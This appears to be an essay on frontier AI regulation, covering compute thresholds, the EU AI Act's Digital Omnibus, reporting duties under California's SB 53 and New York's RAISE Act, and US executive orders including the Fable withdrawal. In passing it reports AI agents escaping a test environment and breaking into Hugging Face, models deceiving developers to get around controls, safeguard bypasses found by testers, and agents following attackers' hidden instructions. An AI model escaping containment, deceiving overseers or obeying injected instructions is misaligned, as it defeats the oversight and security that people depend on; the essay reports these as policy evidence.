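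*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) estimates that training efficiency also improves by about 400% a year. If developers need only a quarter as much computation each year as the year before to produce the same ability, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 1.6 × 10^24 in 2026, well below both thresholds.

Meanwhile, computation has become cheaper, so more developers can afford to pass a fixed threshold with models that are no longer at the frontier. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass the European threshold within months. Raising the threshold would exempt many of these models, but it would also exempt more small, capable ones. Lowering it would cover more of the small, capable models, along with more that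 are no longer at the frontier. The EPA faced a similar choice with airborne particles and solved it by changing what it measured. For AI, that would mean relying more on tests of what a model can do, despite their faults.

Neither threshold appears to have been revised by late 2026. The American one was still 10^26 when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Bengio and other experts also supported revising it and letting companies rebut the presumption of risk.

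The Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, as LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports, but postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk. By April it had not committed to a new number. The EU amended the AI Act that July, but none of the 47 recitals giving legislators' reasons deals with the threshold.

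The EU therefore had expert advice, pressure from two large member states and the legal power to revise its rule, and still took years to decide. The phrase "when necessary" sets no deadline. If the Act had required a published decision on the threshold every year, with reasons, the Commission would at least have had to justify leaving the threshold unchanged.

The Commission can still designate a small but dangerous model if it finds out about the model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to inspect models, block them from the market and fine their developers up to 3% of turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff a few days earlier (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

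### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these problems by regulating large developers instead of individual models. In their example, a law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. Legislators can follow a company's spending even if they can't follow changes in training methods, and the leading companies change much more slowly than their models.

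Such a law could also cover dangers that do not come from any one model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from spies, or neglect to screen employees who could sabotage its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below a compute threshold. Regulators could require the company to report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found, and to disclose any major decision that might greatly increase the risk. They would then not have to decide what counts as a new model, which is difficult when developers adjust the weights almost every week.

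A company might try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating connected companies as one, and that the tactic would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to developers who spend far less. A company that distils a leading model might never spend close to $1 billion, but its model could still help someone make a biological weapon. They recommend large investments in protecting critical infrastructure, and think the leading companies would need special rules even if these abilities spread. The spending threshold would also need updating as costs changed, though probably less often than a compute threshold.

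California combined the two approaches in SB 53, the transparency law it passed in 2025. The law covers developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. From 2027, a state department must review these definitions each year and recommend whether to update them, but the legislature does not have to follow its advice.

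### The Digital Omnibus

The EU left its compute threshold unchanged but amended other parts of the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026. Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, originally due to start on 2 August 2026, will now start on 2 December 2027. The start date for AI built into products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The National Law Review notes that the Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

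The Commission had first proposed a more adaptive plan, in which the duties would start 6 to 12 months after technical standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates (Mondaq, *EU Commission proposes major changes to EU AI Act*). Member states complained that this plan lacked clear criteria and predictability (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act’s key duties*). The EU's data-protection authorities also warned against making important duties depend too heavily on when standards arrived (Kennedys, *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*).

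A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the final law has fixed dates instead. Legislators kept the latest dates from the proposal and removed the condition that might have made the duties start sooner.

One way to tell whether such a change is learning or retreat is to ask whether new evidence about harm or cost prompted it, and whether the opposite evidence would have led to a different decision. By this test, the Omnibus includes some learning and some retreat.

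The clearest example of learning is the Digital Omnibus's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child abuse, a stricter rule prompted by evidence of harm. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the legislators' explanation, which cites the widespread use of such systems since the AI Act passed. Legislators also relaxed a duty to make sure that staff understood AI, after companies reported that it was a burden, especially for small firms, although some of that evidence came from the people who wanted the change.

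The postponement is harder to judge. Legislators said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that enforcing the duties anyway would make compliance much more expensive. This was evidence, and a good reason for some delay. But they cited no evidence that AI used in hiring was less harmful than they had thought, and nobody could have learned how well the duties worked, because the duties had never applied. The evidence also doesn't explain the length of the delay. If the standards are ready early in 2027, companies will still have until December to comply.

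Political pressure also had some influence. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) describes the language of competitiveness and burden reduction that surrounded the law. Raposo thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only postponed those demands. The delay therefore disappoints both people who think the duties are too heavy and people who wanted protection sooner.

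The postponement gives companies more time to prepare, but it also gives unregulated products more time to become established, and some can stay exempt after it ends. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the duties, unless it changes the design significantly or intends the system for public authorities. A hiring program launched in November 2027 could therefore escape rules that would have covered it under the original timetable.

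### Uncertainty for firms and political drift

Companies can object that rules designed to change make it hard to plan. A developer might spend millions meeting a requirement that the regulator drops a year later. McCray and colleagues suggest that some firms would rather have a badly designed rule than one that keeps changing.

But a rule with no plan for revision can be unpredictable too. The Omnibus took effect six days before the original high-risk duties were due to start. Companies that had prepared on time had already paid to comply, while rivals that hadn't prepared got another sixteen months. Under the Commission's conditional plan, companies would have had at least six months' notice.

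The other main objection is that repeated reviews favour whoever is better organised. A large company can send lawyers to every review, while a small campaign group may be able to afford only one. McCray and colleagues think this may be why public-interest groups have not pressed for regular reviews, even when they consider the existing rules too weak.

Reviews do not always weaken a rule. The EPA used them to tighten some standards despite opposition from large industries. Its scientific advisers were separate from the officials who set the standards, and outsiders could sue when the agency missed a deadline. An AI regulator would need similar protections and enough money to commission its own research instead of relying on what companies choose to tell it.

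Legislators also have to decide what happens if a review ends in deadlock. Opponents of a rule can end it by blocking renewal if it has a sunset clause, while supporters can preserve it by blocking any change if it continues by default. Legislators could choose the default by asking which mistake would be harder to undo. A restriction on publishing the weights of a dangerous model should stay in force until somebody shows that it is unnecessary, because nobody can recall the copies. An expensive licence for models that companies run on their own servers could expire unless the regulator makes a case for keeping it, since a company can still withdraw those models if they prove dangerous.

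## Reporting duties and state access to models before restrictions

Officials can revise a rule sensibly only if they know what it has done and how the technology has changed since they wrote it. If a government knows too little to write good rules, its first rule should be one that gathers information. Officials can adopt such a rule, for example a reporting duty, before they know which dangers are real.

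### A proposal from 2021

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic cited Collingridge and proposed that governments learn to measure AI for themselves. They wanted officials to repeat the measurements over time, as statisticians do with inflation. A government would test products already on sale for bias and other faults, track which kinds of research were advancing fastest, and estimate who was using large amounts of computation. If it noticed a surge of research on AI for hacking, for example, it could spend more on cyber-defence.

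Without such a system, they predicted, AI products would keep surprising policymakers and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". This was a good forecast of 2026. According to PYMNTS, the former Biden adviser Saif Khan said that the Trump administration had hired no experts and done no preparatory work, and so ended up with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models. Dean Ball, who had worked in Trump's White House, made much the same complaint.

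According to a footnote in Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 proposal, governments would examine what an ordinary customer could buy and would not seek privileged access to companies' internal information. That made sense while AI laboratories published most of their methods. By 2023 the leading companies published much less, and officials worried that models' abilities might do harm soon after release, or even before it. Later measures therefore either require companies to report what they know privately or give the state access to a model before customers have it.

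### Who reports what

| Measure | Who takes part | What they provide, and when | To whom | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Developers above 10^26 operations | Training plans, security measures and test results, on a continuing basis | Commerce Department | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison for wilful refusal |
| British and American testing agreements | Companies that volunteer | Access to models, often before release | The two countries' AI institutes | None |
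| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of models with systemic risk | Notice within two weeks of meeting the threshold, a risk report by release, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 (in force January 2026) | Developers above 10^26 operations | A public report before release, and critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
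| New York's RAISE Act (in force January 2027) | Much the same developers | Similar public reports, and critical incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Companies that volunteer | Access to models for up to 30 days before selected partners get them | National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies | None in the order |

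The 2023 order gave the earliest warning because it required developers to report a large model while they were still planning to train it. It also required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

Testing agreements let officials try models themselves instead of relying only on what developers report. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has had early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, as the James Madison Institute notes. AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, which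 allow tests in classified settings. Testers sometimes get a version of a model with some safeguards removed, because a model may be capable of tasks it refuses to do. Tech Newsday's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to share AI models with U.S. government* explains that this gives officials a clearer picture of the model's capabilities.

A developer that signs the EU's code of practice also has to explain to the AI Office why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable. The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights.

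California's SB 53 relies more on publication. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish a report on the model's abilities and intended uses. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments in that report and, according to Brookings, review their general safety plans every year. The text of the law, reproduced by Sidley Austin, also requires them to send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Incident reports are much shorter and contain four items, according to Counsel Stack: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

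New York copied most of this, partly because Governor Kathy Hochul would only approve the bill with amendments. The new office can write further rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it may be able to ask companies for more information without a new law. Davis Polk notes that the office can also accept reports made under federal rules, so companies would not have to report the same incident twice. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

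Employees may know what a company has left out of its reports. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also forbids developers from punishing employees for reporting a catastrophic danger, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) blames late amendments for narrowing the protection. An engineer on another team who came across a danger by accident could not rely on this part of the law. In the EU, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

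### The unpublished American framework

The June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The public may get the model later still. The order also forbids using this part of it to create a compulsory licence.

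Officials finished the detailed framework by the start of August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that the framework's details are unclassified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Some of the contents leaked to Axios a day later (*Scoop*, 2026). The framework covers only closed models. It defines a covered model by "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, without making clear what either means. The government must keep the models in high-security storage and log who uses them. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions. The companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels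 industry concerns* (2026) reports fears that others would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about.

On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies. The government soon released 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found only "very partly" revealing. On 30 October it withheld all 30 of the records that mattered most, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The public therefore does not know how many models officials have examined under the framework, or whether any examination changed a release. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) supports rigorous testing of frontier models but objects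 that nobody outside the executive branch can check how officials choose which ones to approve.

### What governments have learned

The clearest successes came from testers working directly with companies. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards after the American and British institutes found ways around them. Both companies had good commercial reasons to fix a security flaw, so nobody had to order them to act. A company might be less cooperative if a finding meant cancelling a product.

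The institutes have also published evidence that others can use. In December 2025 the British institute reported that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. But for one kind of biological misuse, its experts needed over seven hours to do so with a recent model, compared with ten minutes for one released six months earlier. In September 2025 CAISI found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's hidden instructions as those built on leading American models. That was a useful warning to customers, but DeepSeek had already published the weights.

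In June 2026 American officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its tests while agencies carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised by Gizmodo.

Much less is known about what the reporting duties have produced. The Commerce Department apparently never published findings from the reports it received under the 2023 order. California must publish a yearly summary of incident reports starting in 2027, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many it has received or whether they were useful.

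New evidence did change policy in 2026, though mostly without the help of a reporting duty. Anthropic itself had announced that Mythos could find software flaws, and this ability helped motivate the June order, according to the Brennan Center. That summer, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI asked California to expand SB 53's safeguards, according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026). LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that alarm over such incidents led the governor in September to revive parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier.

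### Whether visibility escapes the dilemma

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, public bodies check what the companies say, and legislators use the results to write better rules. This reduces the information problem but leaves the power problem mostly unchanged, because companies keep investing, customers keep buying and developers can still publish weights while officials read the reports.

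The earlier invented example of an uncertain risk can show how much this matters. There was a 0.2 chance that the risk was real, in which case waiting cost 150, and a repealable restriction cost 10 either way. Suppose a reporting duty costs 1. Let *d* be the chance that, if the risk is real, the reports reveal it in time and the government then adopts the restriction. The expected cost is

1 + 0.2 × [10*d* + 150(1 − *d*)] = 31 − 28*d*

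Waiting costs 30 on average, so the reporting duty is better than waiting if *d* is above about 0.04. The immediate restriction costs 10, and reporting costs less than that only if *d* is above 0.75. If the chance that the risk is real is only 0.05, waiting costs 7.5 on average and the restriction still costs 10, so reporting is the cheapest choice if *d* is above 1/7, or about 0.14.

A reporting duty is therefore easy to justify as an alternative to doing nothing, and it suits dangers too unlikely to justify a restriction. For a more likely danger, it is a good substitute for early restriction only if the government is very good at noticing the danger and acting on it. The events of 2026 do not suggest that *d* was close to 0.75 in the United States.

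### What reporting can miss, leak or become

To learn from reporting duties, officials have to know what to ask for. California decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. Legislators would have learned more if they had required an explanation of every escape from a test environment. Even when officials ask for test results, they struggle to convert a score into a level of risk, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose control of AI.

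This objection is a good reason to ask broad questions, including about near misses, and to let officials change them easily. Open-ended testing and protected employees can also reveal things the forms don't cover. A badly chosen question also does less damage than a badly chosen restriction. California lost information about the break-in but did not force anyone to abandon a useful product.

Companies also control much of what the state sees. They write their own safety plans under SB 53, decide whether to volunteer for testing, and may wait until a model is almost finished before submitting it. ZwillGen notes that SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements by developers about catastrophic risks. This helps a little, but somebody has to discover the falsehood first. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal think tank LawAI concluded from the summer's incidents that voluntary reports were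 not enough, and called for compulsory reports and a power to investigate. California has taken a step in that direction with a new law on independent organisations that check AI models for safety.

Anderljung and Korinek warned in January 2024 that knowledge is of limited use to an official who cannot act on it. Whittlestone and Clark foresaw a related failure, in which a government funds a measurement body whose results never reach decision-makers. They suggested starting with small projects that a particular department had requested. Information can also help without any legal power, since companies fix flaws and software owners repair vulnerabilities once they learn of them. But developers are hardest to persuade when they most want to go ahead, so a government needs at least a narrow emergency power from the start. The European Commission now has such a power and can keep a model off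 the market.

Collecting dangerous information in one place creates a target for spies and commercial rivals. A report on a model's ability to design a pathogen might help a terrorist. Legislators have mostly dealt with this by restricting access. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that California's incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, although officials may share them with the legislature and the federal government. The White House has gone much further by withholding its procedures too. Keeping test questions secret is sensible, because a developer could train a model to pass a published test, but that does not justify hiding who decides, how long a review may last or how a company can object. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that an unpublished testing regime violates the rule of law.

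Critics on the right and the left think the American framework has already become a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable and the limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. Just Security had expected the courts to block any mandatory permits that had no basis in legislation. That safeguard depends on a company being willing to sue a government that is also its customer, and a company asked to delay a launch may find it easier to agree.

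The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* sees the same development more favourably, because a workable compulsory regime would need a government test for dangerous abilities. Whether the change is welcome depends on how it happens. A legislature could keep testing separate from licensing by letting a release go ahead after a fixed period unless officials, using a power granted by law, gave written reasons for stopping it. Introducing licences later would then require a vote by legislators.

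The opposite worry is that reporting will replace restrictions that are already needed. A company can cite its published safety plan as proof that nothing more is necessary, and politicians can claim to have dealt with the problem. California's experience is mildly encouraging. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), officials recommended further measures on 18 November 2026, less than a year after SB 53 took effect. They proposed mandatory safety standards, independent testing, a state power to order an emergency shutdown, and a power to cap AI that designs its own successors. These are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. A reporting law could reduce the risk of delay by requiring a public decision on further measures after a set number of serious incidents.

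### Acting on a hacking ability before release

Suppose a company is training a model that will turn out to be able to find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, as Mythos could. The regulator wants hospitals and banks to repair their systems before criminals can use the model. It would need different information at each stage to manage this.

| Stage | What the regulator needs to know | Possible source | What it could then do |
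|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before release | That a company plans to train a much more capable model | Reports of training plans | Prepare tests and check how well the company protects its weights |
| First internal use | How the model scores on hacking tests and which employees can use it | Prompt reports on internal use, or a whistleblower | Require tighter security |
| Four months before release | Whether the model, without safeguards, finds new flaws in important software | Testing by a state institute | Warn the software's owners and arrange early access for them |
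| Final weeks | How many critical flaws the owners have fixed, and whether the safeguards hold | Software owners and outside testers | Allow the release or postpone it until particular repairs are complete |

No American measure in force in 2026 would reliably have supplied all of this. The duty to report training plans no longer applied. SB 53 requires developers to send a summary of internal risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. A company that began using a model the day after sending a summary might not report on it for another three months. Anthropic reportedly used Mythos internally for about a month before the federal government knew, so a model could go from first use to launch between two summaries.

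Thirty days of access is also short for this purpose. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. If testing takes a month, the regulator needs the model about four months before general release. A limited release to the people who repair software can provide some of that time, which is a good argument for the "trusted partners" in the June order.

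The regulator would also have to decide in advance which test result would justify a delay. For example, it could delay any model that, without expert help, breaks into a fully updated common operating system. Without such a standard, officials and the company could spend the whole testing period arguing about what the results meant, as they did over Fable in June.

None of this would have required anyone in 2023 to predict that hacking would be the first serious danger, because the same early notice and access would also be useful if a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. The regulator would have fewer options in that case, since developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than updating software. It would probably have to block public access to that ability indefinitely and prevent the company from publishing the weights.

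## The reversal of early US measures and the return of controls

The United States dropped most of its early controls on frontier AI before anyone could see how well they worked. Less than eighteen months later, the administration that had dropped the federal controls was deciding who could use two companies' newest models.

### SB 1047 and its veto

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would have had to send safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable if models they controlled caused harm. They would also have needed a way to shut their models down. Starting in 2027, the state would have updated the bill's thresholds every year,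 subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models.

Much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). The state's chamber of commerce said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024).

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, although he agreed with its author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting (Newsom, 2024). His main objection was to the bill's focus on the largest models, not its timing. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give people "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored where people used a model and imposed strict standards on even its most basic functions.

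OpenAI had released o1-mini that month, which supports Newsom's point about small models. His complaint about basic functions is weaker, because a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous even if most customers use it to write emails. He also wanted an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, which was partly a request for more evidence.

### Biden's order and the chip rule

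By the end of October 2024, federal agencies had completed more than a hundred actions under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). The Commerce Department's quarterly reporting rule was still a proposal when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office. According to Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, he called the duty to share safety tests one of Biden's most "radical practices" and said it threatened to slow innovation and hand China the lead. Three days later he signed a new order. According to ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it required officials to review policies made under the old order and, if necessary, suspend or revise any that conflicted with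 the new approach.

In its last week, the Biden administration had also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited the number of advanced chips that many countries could buy and controlled exports of the weights of some advanced closed models. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the Commerce Department began to rescind the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, and promised a replacement without giving a date. The department argued, before the rule could be tested in practice, that it would hold back American innovation.

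Older limits on selling chips to China remained, with exceptions. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reports that the department tightened its chip controls again in November 2026 after a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

The US AI Safety Institute survived, but in June 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). The law firm WilmerHale expects members of Congress to ask whether leadership and staff changes have affected the center's independence (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026).

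### Washington against the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates senators' opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the provision's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

The ban would have been much harder to correct than most of the laws it would have blocked, because a state can amend its own AI law within a year, but no state could have ended the federal ban before 2035. Like Section 230, the ban would have committed the country to restraint before anyone knew what the technology would do.

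Republican lawmakers tried again in November to block states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). When that failed too, Trump signed an order on 11 December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. Under the order, states with burdensome laws could lose some federal broadband money.

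The order could pressure states but not repeal their laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC has since contested every federal attempt to override those laws and argues that no president or agency can erase them. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act within days of the order, California's SB 53 took effect three weeks after it, and Illinois passed its own frontier law in 2026.

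Some members of Congress then looked for a compromise. A bipartisan House draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years instead of ten (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). OpenAI proposed copying the main state laws into federal law and then overriding the states, which the Institute for Security and Technology calls "reverse federalism". In September some House Democrats wanted to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, but CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* describes Congress as stalled.

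### Nineteen days without Fable

The administration began to reconsider its approach in the spring of 2026, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested checking new models before release "just like an FDA drug". In May Trump called off the signing of a draft order a few hours beforehand because it might slow American companies in their race with China, according to Just Security. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary testing.

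Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by turning both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no details of the danger.

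Anthropic understood that somebody had shown officials how to get around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government's letter contained no evidence that outsiders could use to check the claim.

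The American government had access to Fable, but there was no agreed standard for how serious a bypass had to be before the government would withdraw a model. Anthropic says that it worked with the American and British governments and private testers for weeks before the launch, and that together they spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. It warned that applying the June standard to every company would essentially halt new releases, since nobody can yet make a model that resists every bypass.

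The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used its power to tell an individual company, by confidential letter, that it needs a licence for an export. The regulation the department cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality.

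Under the same rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. But a person who types a question into Fable receives an answer and never sees the weights or the code. The department had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and it had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory might copy much of a model's ability by collecting the model's answers. The essay calls this argument strained, because the rules do not treat releasing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the program.

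The rescinded chip rule might have given the department a firmer starting point, because it would have created an official export category for the weights of advanced models. Officials would probably still have had to argue that letting a model answer a question counts as exporting it.

Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. OpenAI had confirmed on 26 June that it would release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of organisations vetted by the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the limited release to pressure from the administration and warns that such limits could help Chinese companies.

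Many commentators called this licensing in practice. Conner adds in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) that outsiders do not know whether companies may share the models with foreign governments. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a critic of Biden's order, told Fortune that the result would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that by the end of June some people in the industry were wishing for Biden-style regulation.

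### What survived

| Measure | Legal form | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | State bill | Vetoed, though California officials now recommend some similar powers |
| Reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 | Presidential order | Revoked |
| Quarterly reports to the Commerce Department | Proposed federal regulation | Never finished |
| Export controls on model weights | Federal regulation | Rescinded before they took effect |
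| Limits on selling chips to China | Federal regulation | In force with exceptions |
| US AI Safety Institute | Office in the Commerce Department | Renamed twice, still operating |
| SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law | State laws | Still on the books, though New York's takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | EU regulation | In force, with some duties postponed |

None of the statutes has been repealed, while most of the measures that depended on the president or a department are gone. But California, New York and Illinois all had Democratic governors, who were unlikely to follow Trump's lead, so the table doesn't show how much of this difference is due to legal form and how much to party.

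### Rival explanations

Federal officials named very little that they had learned since these measures were adopted, which suggests that they did not drop them for being premature. Nobody had yet followed the quarterly reporting rule or the controls on model weights, so there was no record of what either would cost or reveal. The Republican Party had promised to repeal Biden's order in its platform of July 2024, two months before the Commerce Department proposed the reporting rule. Newsom's veto is slightly easier to explain as a response to a premature bill, because he asked for more evidence, but he mainly objected that the bill was badly targeted.

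These measures could disappear so quickly because they depended on executive power, but that does not explain why anyone wanted to remove them. The AI Safety Institute also had no law to protect it, yet it survived. A Conservative government set up Britain's institute, and Labour took power the following year. Leicht observed in a December 2024 Tech Policy Press essay that Labour seemed to be keeping most of the Conservatives' commitments on AI safety. A government can therefore choose to keep an inherited measure that it could easily cancel.

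The revocation of Biden's order coincided exactly with the change of president. Seven weeks earlier, Leicht had warned that safety advocates had failed to protect the order from partisan attack. But party does not explain why a Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 after a Democratic legislature passed it. It also does not explain why a Republican Senate rejected the ban on state laws, or why the president who revoked Biden's order restricted AI models in 2026.

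Pressure from industry and rivalry with China fit the reasons officials gave for the reversal. Companies fought SB 1047, and Trump cited innovation and China when he attacked Biden's order. If these were the only causes, though, there should have been even fewer restrictions in 2026, when AI companies were spending much more on politics. Rivalry delayed the May order, but it can also lead to tighter controls, as it did with chips, and the June directive was aimed at foreigners.

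If governments relaxed because the expected harm had not appeared, they should have become stricter once the danger looked more real. This explanation fits 2026 better than the others do, since the administration changed course soon after Mythos was found to be good at hacking. It fits 2025 less well, because California and New York passed frontier laws that year even though there had still been no catastrophe.

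Thierer suspected a more personal motive for the June directive. R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) quotes him as saying that the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* makes a similar argument, citing Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The dispute may explain why Anthropic received an order without warning while OpenAI received a request, but it does not explain why the government also wanted to limit GPT-5.6.

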